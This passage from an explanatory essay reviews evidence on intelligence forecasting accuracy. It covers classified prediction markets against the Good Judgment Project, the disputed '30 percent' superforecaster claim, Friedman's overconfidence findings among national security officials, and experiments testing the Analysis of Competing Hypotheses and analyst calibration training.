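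Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered with a weather example. If someone forecasts the average temperature in Toronto for each month of next year, then copies the forecasts from a weather website, the two lists will be highly correlated because summer is warmer than winter, even though the person copied the website faithfully. A reader's personal forecast and the report's forecast should likewise agree to some extent, because both are about the same events.

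To separate the two effects, they compared each reader's interpretation of a report with the *other* readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced it. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 for a reader's own forecasts. Squaring these gives 7 and 18 percent, which suggests that personal opinion accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in how readers interpreted the reports. This is a good answer to the 0.52 figure. It also weakens the 0.98 figure, which rests on only five people. They did not all read the same reports, so a reader who happened to get the easier questions would score well on both tasks.

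Lehner and Stastny also argue that there may be no "true" probability for readers to recover, because a writer who says "fair chance" may have nothing more exact in mind. They say they measured the reports as readers understood them, so any reader bias would help explain the poor score rather than make it invalid. This is reasonable, since a president also has to interpret the reports. But if some of the error comes from readers' interpretations, the study can't show that the reports' writers were worse forecasters than the traders.

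Mandel's more damaging finding was that the readers, five analysts working alone, forecast about as well as the market. Before they opened the reports, their own forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194 and were not significantly less accurate than the market's. Their interpretations of the reports scored 0.252, about the same as always saying 50 percent. After reading the reports, their own forecasts were marginally more accurate than the market's. Mandel concluded that the study neither confirms nor rules out a benefit from markets. In their reply, Lehner and Stastny still suggest that combining independent forecasts may explain the market's lead, but they don't explain why individuals did as well without combining forecasts.

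The market was more accurate than the reports as people interpreted them, and it gave everyone the same number. It is much less clear whether the market was more accurate than the analysts themselves. Mandel wanted the agencies to give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way. One group of analysts would use the seven official probability phrases and another would write numbers, so that nobody would have to guess what the analysts meant.

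Reading the reports didn't make the readers significantly more accurate. Their forecasts improved in 113 cases and got worse in 91. But in 37 cases a reader moved away from what the report implied, and 32 of those moves improved the forecast. Stastny and Lehner take this as a sign that readers learned something useful from the analysis even when its forecast was wrong. A simpler explanation is that the reports overpredicted, so moving away from them often meant lowering the forecast for an event that didn't happen.

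### Where the 30 percent came from

On November 1, 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top outside forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average" analyst with access to secret intercepts. He got the findings from someone in the project. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, later described this as a leak and said the agencies never denied the claim.

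The claim changed as it spread. NPR repeated it, and the publisher of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* describes the book as offering methods that let superforecasters beat professional analysts "with access to classified data". In a 2017 article, Mellers and colleagues wrote that superforecasters had outperformed American analysts on the same questions by roughly 30 percent. They cited an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official in charge of the tournament, and three coauthors.

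The research consultancy Arb went looking for the evidence, and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found no other study behind the claim. Goldstein and colleagues had used 139 questions from the tournament's third year, which ran from August 2013 to May 2014 and which administrators had also posted on the ICPM. The market's average daily score was 0.23 and that of the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm was 0.15, a difference of 34.7 percent before rounding. (These are presumably on IARPA's original scale, so they would be about 0.115 and 0.075 on the 0-to-1 scale.)

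Ignatius can't have relied on this result. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. They say he may have heard about the second year's results, but they don't know. The original claim therefore has no published data behind it, and the study people cite to support it tested something else.

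The study tested an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, which applied the project's weighting and extremizing to the latest forecasts of selected volunteers. These volunteers included thousands of ordinary forecasters and several dozen superforecasters. The study compared the algorithm's forecasts with a market price that had not been adjusted in this way. It did not compare superforecasters as a separate group with anyone or score individual analysts.

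ICPM traders chose their own questions, and nobody knows how often they stayed within their areas of expertise. Ruhl notes that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the ruble for a break from work.

Goldstein and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between the classified market (the ICPM) and the project's own prediction market for volunteers. Arb concluded that the two did about equally well. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run Arb, report in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) that the volunteers' market was about 10 percent better, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the ICPM. The volunteers therefore did worse than the ICPM, about as well or better, depending on how researchers combined their forecasts.

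*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes a remark from the project that is consistent with this. According to the remark, the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30 percent, and superforecasters beat the project's own public market by about the same margin. If so, the two markets were about equally accurate.

Arb first wrote that superforecasters won the 2013–14 comparison, then corrected this after a reader objected and Good Judgment confirmed that the reader was right. Good Judgment also admitted that its own website had used imprecise language. Arb and Good Judgment still disagree about what the result implies. Arb thinks the gap was partly due to the algorithm, and that nobody knows how well a poll of intelligence analysts would do with the same algorithm. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no direct comparison exists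 but offer an indirect one. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit, which had beaten the ICPM the year before.

That chain of comparisons is weak evidence. The two comparisons used different years and questions, and failing to find a difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally good. Good Judgment also has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Still, the superforecasters were so far ahead of other volunteers that it would be surprising if their market had done no better than the ICPM. It is less clear whether they would have beaten the ICPM's best 60 traders, which is arguably the question that matters for an agency considering whether to look outside for talent.

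### Why the algorithm won

The way the project combined its forecasts is the best-supported explanation. Volunteers from much the same pool did much better under one method than another. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) ran a more controlled test in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* They asked traders to state a probability from 0 to 100 before every trade, which produced two forecasts from the same person at the same moment. Combining the stated probabilities with algorithms already shown to work was at least as accurate as the market price, and using both together was more accurate than the price alone. The traders evidently had useful opinions that their trades did not fully convey.

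Goldstein and colleagues picked All Surveys Logit as the best of about 20 methods after seeing the results, which would have made it look slightly more accurate than it was. They point out that several of the project's other methods came within 2 percent of it, so a lucky pick can't explain much of a gap of almost 35 percent.

The ICPM's administrators might not have closed the gap by extremizing their prices, which would probably have made the forecasts less accurate on Stastny and Lehner's questions. With an exponent of 2, a price of 30 percent would have dropped to about 16, closer to the 11 percent of those events that happened. But a price of 70 would have risen to about 84, and only 4 of those 15 events happened. The Brier score for the two groups combined would have got worse. Giving more weight to people with good records might have helped more. Arb thinks it plausible that the project's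 method would have improved the analysts' forecasts dramatically, but this is a guess.

Thin trading probably hurt the market too. Several hundred regular traders may leave only a handful on any one question, and Ruhl's white paper argues that classified markets will always struggle with this because so few people are allowed to join. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a study of over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, compared the ICPM's kind of automated market maker with an ordinary exchange, where buyers and sellers must find each other. The automated market was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders or soon after a question opened. So the ICPM had a sensible design for a small market, but no design can replace the opinions of people who don't trade. The project's own market may have had the same problem, which would explain why the two markets tied.

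The volunteers received a small payment, while the analysts traded for points alongside their normal work. The payment could have made the volunteers try harder, but it can't easily explain why the algorithm beat the project's own market, where the traders were also volunteers. It also isn't clear that real money makes markets more accurate. Of three studies that Arb lists, two found no real difference, and one found that real money improved accuracy on topics other than sports.

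The scoring rule also created a subtler incentive problem. IARPA averaged scores over the days a question was open, and many questions closed early if the event happened. Suppose a question lasts at most two days, and the event has a 25 percent chance of happening on the first day and a 25 percent chance on the second, so on the first morning its true probability is 50 percent. If the event happens on the first day, that morning's forecast determines the whole score, but otherwise it determines only half. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 60 percent that morning, not 50. As Arb points out, this gave the project's forecasters a reason to aim a little high that ICPM traders did not have. Few volunteers are likely to have noticed, so the effect was probably small.

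One possible explanation for the tie between the two markets is that analysts trust secrets too much. Ruhl cites experiments in which people gave more weight to information because it was secret, whatever its quality. If analysts did the same on the ICPM, an intercepted rumor could have moved the price more than a better newspaper story. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, because nobody has compared how traders with and without classified information answered the same questions in the same market. The tie is consistent with secrets helping and excess trust in them cancelling the gain, but it is also consistent with the simpler explanation that secrets made little difference to these questions.

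IARPA's questions may have understated the value of secret information. They needed outcomes that anyone could verify, and public sources tend to be good on such subjects. Secret information should matter most when a government is hiding its plans. Leech and Yagudin mention the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American intelligence agencies had been warning of the danger since early December, first calling the risk "notable" and later "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did not put the chance of an invasion above 50 percent until mid-February. On February 18, less than a week before the attack, they gave Russian troops only a 15 percent chance of entering Kyiv. Anticipating such attacks is a central purpose of intelligence agencies, though this is a single case, and one that people remember because the agencies got it right.

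## Two thousand national security officials tested on their judgment

The ICPM's regular traders chose to forecast alongside their normal work, and the first Canadian results came from only 15 people, so we can't infer from either group how well an ordinary colonel or diplomat judges uncertainty. Between 2015 and 2023, Jeffrey Friedman collected judgments from a much broader group of national security officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that they were severely overconfident, whereas Mandel and Barnes had found underconfidence in Canada.

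### Thirty to forty statements at a sitting

Friedman worked with the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Officers in North America and Europe normally need a degree from such a school once they reach the rank of colonel, so many of the students are on their way to senior posts. In most classes, more than 90 percent of students took part. Altogether, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgments. About three-quarters were serving in the military, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies.

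Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. About 4 percent were forecasts, for example that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman mostly used facts because he could score the answers immediately and show the officials their results. Someone who doesn't know whether a statement about the present is true still has to judge how likely it is, as analysts did in 2002 when they assessed whether Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons.

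The officials had little reason to think hard about a classroom survey, and Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition. He argues that intuition matters because first impressions shape later analysis, and because senior people often skip the analysis. His example is the Bush administration's assumption that the US military could easily stabilize Iraq after toppling Saddam Hussein. These are good reasons to study intuition, but a survey can't show how much of the bias would remain after weeks of work on a real problem.

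### How knowledge can score worse than ignorance

When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true only 57 percent of the time. When they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 percent. Sixteen percent scored worse than 0.335, the expected score from picking whole numbers between 0 and 100 at random.

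Yet the officials did know something. The statements they put at 90 percent were true more often than the ones they put at 10 percent (57 against 32 percent). Their problem was that a bold answer has to be right fairly often before it beats a shrug. Suppose someone gives a set of statements the probability q, which is above 50 percent, and a share p of them are true. The average score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². With a little algebra, this is below 0.25 only if:

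p > (q + 0.5) / 2

The break-even rate is the midpoint between 50 percent and the stated probability, so statements made at 90 percent must be true more than 70 percent of the time. Tetlock's pundits roughly broke even at that level, with about 70 percent of their 90 percent forecasts coming true, but Friedman's officials fell well short of breaking even.

| Stated probability | True for the officials | True for online respondents | True in the Good Judgment Project | Needed to beat "50 percent" |
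|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| 90% | 57% | – | – | 70% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% | 72.5% |

The online respondents were 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as a War College class of 2015. They did about as badly as the officials. Friedman has also found similar biases among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals, according to *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, a news article from his university, Dartmouth. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers did much better, but they answered different questions, could skip the ones they disliked and could revise their answers for months.

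Breaking down the Brier score shows how the officials' overconfidence outweighed their knowledge. An official might put half the statements at 90 percent and half at 10 percent. At the rates Friedman found, 57 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second would be true. The outcome variance is 0.247. Discrimination subtracts 0.016, but the calibration penalty adds 0.079, about five times as much, for a final score of 0.310. If the official had answered 57 and 32 percent instead, the score would have been 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time.

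Friedman calculates that 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had expressed less certainty in every answer. He also found that the officials with the most extreme answers tended to have the worst scores. Those officials didn't necessarily know less than the others, because when nearly everyone is overconfident, the most extreme answers will get the worst scores even if everyone knows the same amount.

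### A lean towards "true"

The officials' 90 percent estimates were 33 points too high, while their 10 percent estimates were 22 points too low, although both express the same degree of certainty. This difference might mean that people are too ready to believe statements they are shown, or only that Friedman happened to write more false statements than true ones.

Friedman wrote pairs of opposite statements and randomly gave each official one from each pair. Some estimated the chances that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chances of the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent on average, and the total exceeded 100 percent for 244. Because the officials saw both versions equally often,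 the wording of any one statement can't explain the result.

A total of 110 means that the typical answer was 5 points too high. This upward bias is small compared with the overconfidence, but it is about large enough to explain the lopsided errors. Subtracting 5 points from every answer would change the gaps of 33 and 22 points to 28 and 27. This is only a rough check, since the bias may be stronger for some answers than for others.

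Friedman suggests two causes. It may be easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, and people answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. An analyst whose minister asks "Is Iraq building a bomb?" is in much the same position as someone answering a survey. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman recommends that analysts divide the probability among all the plausible explanations instead of judging one of them alone.

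The same lean may have contributed to other errors. The nuclear estimates of 1957 and 1958 predicted too many bombs, and both the classified market and the written reports overestimated the chances of events that mostly didn't happen. But 5 points would explain only a small part of errors that large. Forecasters who ignore how rarely governments fall or wars begin will also predict these events too often, and Friedman's paired questions don't test for that.

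### Two minutes of warning

Friedman also tested whether a warning would help. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a short text saying that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had expressed less certainty. The officials spent an average of two minutes on the text, which included a graph of the earlier results. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not read it.

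This is a real gain for two minutes' reading, and it held for men and women, soldiers and civilians, and Americans and foreigners. But the average official who had read the warning would still have scored better by answering 50 percent every time, because the warning closed only about 40 percent of the gap.

Friedman estimates that 91 percent of the improvement came from people answering with less certainty. He measured certainty as the average distance between a person's answers and 50 percent, which was 28 points without the warning and 23 with it. The margin of error runs from 65 to 148 percent, so reduced certainty could explain all of the improvement.

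A simple calculation supports this. Suppose an official answers every question with either 78 or 22 percent, and is on the right side of 50 percent for 56.7 percent of them. That official scores 0.291. If the official moves every answer 5 points closer to 50 percent and changes nothing else, the score falls to 0.272, about the same as that of the group that read the warning. Real answers vary much more, but the example shows that the officials could have improved as much as they did without any new skill.

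For these officials, it matters little whether the gain is skill or caution. They were far too certain, and a person who learns to say 73 instead of 78 gives better advice. But a skilled judge would also become more certain where certainty is justified, and a blanket warning doesn't encourage that. Kelly and Mandel (2024) found, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, that after a commercial course, Canadian analysts became less confident even on questions where they had been underconfident before, as Mandel and Tetlock had feared.

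Friedman could survey each class only once, so nobody knows whether the officials were still more careful a month later. He acknowledges that a short text may only prime people to answer cautiously, and that students may be unusually willing to take advice. Regularly scoring officials' judgments might help more than a short text. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about COVID-19, notes that overconfidence depends on how often people get feedback on their accuracy and in what form. Every class told Friedman that this sort of feedback was new to them.

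### Why the Canadian analysts looked so different

Friedman's study and the Canadian one differ in many ways, and almost any of those differences could explain their opposite results. Friedman's data can rule out some explanations, and other studies help assess a few more.

The officials' lean towards "true" wasn't caused by the use of numbers, because it also appeared when they used words. Most officials had to give percentages, which may have been unfamiliar, but in four of the surveys Friedman randomly assigned some of them to use the official phrases instead. When these officials called a statement "almost certain", it was false 32 percent of the time, while statements they said had a "remote chance" of being true were true only 12 percent of the time.

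The officials were even more overconfident about the future than about the present, so the factual questions probably don't explain why they look worse than the people Mandel and Barnes studied, who were scored only on forecasts, either. Friedman warns that the forecasts may have been harder than the factual questions, and there were only about 2,500 of them, so the size of the difference means little, but the results do show that overconfidence wasn't confined to facts.

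Canadians do not seem to be naturally cautious either. Friedman reports that his findings hold at each of the four schools, including the Canadian one. All 19 classes were overconfident, and soldiers and civilians did not differ significantly.

Expertise is harder to assess because Friedman did not compare officials' answers inside and outside their own fields. The Canadian analysts wrote about a region they studied full-time, whereas an official who had spent twenty years on submarines might have to answer a question about Boko Haram. Expertise may well have made the Canadian analysts more accurate, but it doesn't obviously make people less sure of themselves, and Tetlock's experts were still overconfident.

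That leaves two explanations that seem more important: how the questions were chosen, and whether anyone reviewed the answers.

Kelly and Mandel's study tested intelligence analysts in conditions much like Friedman's. Before their course, 70 Canadian analysts answered quick factual questions about city populations, alone and without a manager watching. On true-or-false statements, such as whether New York had more people than Tokyo, about 80 percent of their answers were correct and they were underconfident. Kelly and Mandel had expected them to be overconfident without the usual pressure. When the same analysts had to give a range that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population, they were badly overconfident.

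So people who answer quickly, alone and without review aren't always overconfident. Much depends on the type and difficulty of the question. Overconfidence usually occurs on hard questions, and Friedman's statements were evidently hard to judge, since officials who put a statement at 80 percent were right little more than half the time.

Some of the difficulty may come from how researchers pick questions. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a paper on how people judge probabilities, describes an argument by Gigerenzer, Juslin and other psychologists that test writers favor tricky questions with surprising answers, so people who rely on a rule that is usually right do badly. When researchers draw their questions at random from a natural set, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears. Friedman got similar results for nearly every subset of his questions, but that doesn't rule out this explanation,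 because surprising facts could be over-represented in every subject. Kelly and Mandel paired cities from a United Nations list of the largest ones, which leaves less room for tricky questions.

The Canadian analysts also largely chose what to forecast, which could hide overconfidence. Suppose an analyst knows half of a subject well and half badly. On the familiar half, she says 90 percent and is right 95 percent of the time. On the unfamiliar half, she says 80 percent and is right 60 percent of the time. If she writes only about the familiar half, she will look underconfident. If a researcher sets questions on both halves, her average answer is 85 percent, she is right 77.5 percent of the time, and she looks overconfident. Friedman's officials couldn't skip the questions they knew little about. They could only answer 50 percent, and they did that too seldom.

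Easy questions still can't explain why Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence on the harder and more important forecasts. Review and accountability fit that pattern better. Friedman similarly suggests in a footnote that most officials may be overconfident by instinct, and that their organizations may overcorrect. He can't test this idea with his data, because none of his officials wrote a report that a manager then questioned.

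A study of Dutch trainees falls somewhere between the two. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, scored 105 reports by military and civilian analysts on a four-week course in the Netherlands armed forces. The trainees spent up to two weeks on a real security question, using public sources and formal analytic techniques. Their Brier score was 0.185, much better than the score of Friedman's officials, but the questions were too different for the comparison to show much. The trainees were still overconfident when they gave probabilities above 50 percent. Of the 25 events they called an even chance, only 28 percent happened, which again suggests a tendency to expect things to happen.

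Careful work therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people as cautious as the Canadian analysts. Working together may not be enough either, since reports by groups of three or four trainees were not significantly more accurate than reports by individuals. But the sample is small, and the individuals wrote their reports after the group exercise, so they may have applied what they learned from it. The trainees presumably lacked a manager who would have to defend the report to a prime minister's office.

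The evidence doesn't isolate one cause, because Barnes's unit both chose its forecasts and reviewed them, while Friedman's officials did neither. To separate the two effects, a researcher could give a unit like Barnes's a fixed list of questions, record each analyst's first answer in private, and then score both the first answers and those produced by the usual review. If the first answers were overconfident and the reviewed ones were not, review would explain the difference.

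Until someone does this, Friedman's practical advice needs a limit. He tells officials to treat a likely event as closer to 60 percent than 90, and to make the same adjustment to what other people tell them. That is sensible for a colleague's snap opinion, but it would be a serious mistake for a Canadian intelligence report, because the correction Mandel and Barnes fitted moves a 90 percent forecast up to 99.

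## Experiments on analysts' training and standard techniques

Long before Friedman surveyed his officials, intelligence agencies tried to remedy poor judgment by teaching analysts structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for working through a problem on paper. In devil's advocacy, for example, one analyst argues against the others' view. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) notes that the agencies had long known that expert intuition has drawbacks. But for years analysts could choose whether to use the techniques.

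Many people attributed the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already believes. In 2004, after that error and the September 11 attacks, Congress required American agencies to use structured techniques, and Britain and other allies made similar reforms. Almost nobody checked whether the techniques made judgments more accurate. A 2009 US government manual said that the best known of them, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), "has proved to be a highly effective technique". *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the manual cited no evidence for this.

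### How the matrix works, and where it departs from Bayes' rule

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop people from settling too early on a favorite explanation. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Taking one piece of evidence at a time, the analyst rates how well it fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely. The last steps are to check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items and to list future events that would support or undermine it.

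Leaving out the positive ratings probably comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's point that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Mandel and colleagues reply that intelligence questions are rarely about universal laws. For example, one conflicting fact seldom rules out the hypothesis that Iran is building a nuclear weapon.

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, counts evidence both for and against a hypothesis. It multiplies the odds before any evidence by how much more likely each clue is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a country is preparing either a missile test or an ordinary exercise. The ratings below come from an example by Mandel and colleagues, and the percentages are one reasonable translation of them.

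| Clue | Rating for a test | Chance of the clue if a test | Rating for an exercise | Chance of the clue if an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel trucks arrive | 2 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Tracking ships leave port | 2 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Troops close the roads | 2 | 90% | 1 | 70% |
| Engineers move to the site | 2 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| No warning to shipping | −2 | 10% | −1 | 30% |

ACH favors an exercise, with a score of −1 against −2 for a test, because it gives no weight to the four clues that point to a test. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule favors a test instead. Multiplying the percentages gives 0.066 for a test and 0.026 for an exercise, so the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favor of a test, a probability of 71 percent.

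The base rate matters too. If only one in ten such episodes is a test, the same evidence leaves the chance of a test at about 22 percent, so an exercise is more likely. The ACH score doesn't change, because the table doesn't include base rates.

The scores also depend on how readily an analyst uses the harshest rating. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five clues count mildly against hypothesis A and three clues count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three give A a score of −5. The first rates every clue against B as −2, for a total of −6, and so prefers A. The second gives two of them −2 and one −1, for a total of −5, and sees a tie. The third gives each −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B.

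### Fifty British analysts and a captured stranger

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, took their agency's half-day ACH course and then used the technique on an exercise. The other half did the exercise before taking the course.

In the exercise, the analysts had to estimate the probability that a man from an imaginary region belonged to each of its four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve facts about the man (such as that he spoke a language called Zimban), and how common each trait was in each tribe. A truth serum guaranteed that his answers were honest. The correct probabilities came from Bayes' rule, assuming the facts were independent.

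| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the clues alone | Correct probability | ACH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% | −7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% | −7 |

The ACH scores here assume that an analyst gives −2 when only 10 percent of a tribe would fit a clue, −1 when 25 percent would, and no negative score when 40 percent or more would. All four tribes then tie, and three still tie when positive ratings are counted as well. The exercise was therefore unusually hard for any method that scores evidence on a five-point scale. Ignoring the base rates would also lead to error, because the clues alone point to the smallest tribe.

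In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the same analysts' written work. The results below come from both papers.

| | Used ACH | Did not use ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
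| Took account of base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) did not make the analysts more accurate. Mandel and colleagues argue that it can even do harm, but in a sample of 50, the differences in error and in probability totals between ACH users and the other analysts were small enough to be due to chance. It is clearer that ACH users made less use of base rates, which follows from the technique's design. They were much better at judging which clues were useful, but the analysts who judged the clues best were hardly more accurate than the rest.

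The experiment compared ACH with a lighter kind of structured thinking, rather than with pure intuition. Participants in the comparison group were told to consider all the hypotheses, name the most telling clues and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Fourteen of the 25 drew a table much like Heuer's without prompting.

Dhami and colleagues also tested how analysts use the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in practice. The official rule is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis, but just 5 of the 25 trained analysts did this, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The researchers think the analysts' method improves on the official rule because it discards less information. British defence intelligence had already changed the rule, and its handbook tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

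### Making probabilities add up

The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. Probabilities that follow such rules are called coherent, and these were far from coherent. When the analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, their two answers did add up to about 100 percent. They went wrong with four hypotheses, probably because people ask whether the evidence supports each one and forget to leave some probability for the others.

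Mandel and colleagues corrected this after the fact. If an analyst gives 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, the total is 20 points too high. Subtracting 5 from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25, the closest set of numbers that adds up to 100. In general, when n probabilities add up to 1 + d, the correction subtracts d/n from each. The sum of their squared errors then falls by exactly d²/n, whatever the truth is, because the true values also add up to 1. (If the subtraction would make a probability negative, the method sets it to zero and adjusts the others, which still can't increase the squared error.)

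The correction therefore can't worsen a Brier score, so it is safer than the recalibration that Mandel and Barnes fitted to the Canadian forecasts. It also needs no record of past accuracy. In an experiment in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, the correction always improved accuracy, as expected from the arithmetic.

For the British analysts, the correction cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, or 35 percent. Averaging all 50 corrected answers cut it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61 percent. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining just three analysts' answers, and giving more weight to analysts whose answers were more coherent did not help.

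These gains look less impressive beside two simple benchmarks. Giving each tribe 25 percent would have produced an error of about 0.13, slightly better than the typical analyst after correction. Using the tribes' population shares would have produced an error of about 0.10, close to that of the average of all 50 analysts. Much of the improvement came from correcting inflated probabilities. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging cut the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because random answers average out to an even split. But larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, which didn't happen with the random answers, so averaging also pooled knowledge that individual analysts lacked.

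An agency could use both steps with little effort by asking three analysts for their probabilities before anyone edits the report. It would need probabilities for all the alternatives, because there is nothing to correct when a report calls one outcome "likely" and gives no probabilities for the others.

### Later experiments

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, ran a similar test on people playing analysts. They compared ACH with a method that took people through Bayes' rule step by step. Neither improved accuracy, so Heuer's rule for counting evidence isn't the only weakness. ACH again made the probabilities less coherent, while correcting and averaging the probabilities made them much more accurate.

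Karvetski and Mandel (2020) found in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that averaged judgments were also more accurate before people used ACH than after, and that the gap grew with the size of the group. A likely reason is that ACH led people to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't cancel out. For example, when two clues always appeared together, so that the second added nothing, ACH users counted them as separate evidence, and they did so more when the overlap was more obvious. Real analysts face the same problem when several reports trace back to one informant.

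One objection to these experiments was that real evidence doesn't arrive as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented police cases and asked them to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came in phrases such as "likely" and in the letter-and-number ratings that NATO uses for sources. Since these cases had no correct answer, the researchers checked whether the graduates' conclusions fitted the probabilities they had attached to the phrases and ratings. ACH users did no better than the others on any test of coherence, and they also gave weight to evidence that should have favored neither side.

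### Training that changes probabilities

Some training has worked better. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a short lesson in turning percentages into counts. Suppose 10 of 100 suspects belong to a gang. If 8 of those 10 use a certain phone and 18 of the other 90 do, then 8 of the 26 people with the phone are gang members, or 31 percent. Before the lesson, 53 percent of the analysts consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable. Afterwards 83 percent did. Mandel tested them immediately, on problems like those in the lesson, so the study doesn't show whether they would forecast better in their work.

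The commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested on Canadian analysts has six videos and takes three to four hours, with repeated quizzes and feedback. It teaches people to check their confidence in an answer by imagining two bets. The first pays $1,000 if the answer is right, and the second pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. If they prefer the first bet, they should raise their stated confidence, and if they prefer the second, they should lower it. The course also tells people to assume their answer is wrong and explain why, which mostly pushes them to lower their confidence.

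After the course, the analysts' overconfidence about estimated ranges shrank a great deal, but their underconfidence on true-or-false statements grew. Averaged over both types of question, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, which looks like almost perfect calibration only because the two errors offset each other. Their accuracy on the true-or-false statements fell by about 4 points, so their confidence must have fallen by more.

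Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence generally without teaching people when to be confident. Further evidence for this is that analysts who improved more on one type of question did not improve more on the other, and that the course focuses mainly on overconfidence. The study had no comparison group, and it provides little evidence about lasting effects because most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course. There is better evidence for the training that volunteers received in IARPA's tournament, which improved scores by 6 to 11 percent on real forecasts over months.

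### Does rigorous work produce accurate forecasts?

Agencies also review finished reports against their tradecraft standards, on the assumption that careful work leads to accurate judgments. Manger and van der Weide tested this assumption on their 105 Dutch trainee reports, in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies*. They rated the reports on the American scale, leaving out two standards that didn't apply and the part of the accuracy standard that covers whether judgments proved correct. The reports averaged 8.2 out of a possible 21 points.

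Reports rated more rigorous had lower (better) Brier scores, but the correlation was only −0.36, so rigor accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in accuracy. The link was stronger when accuracy was judged only by whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50 percent, excluding 50–50 forecasts, but about a quarter of the successful forecasts still came from poorly rated reports.

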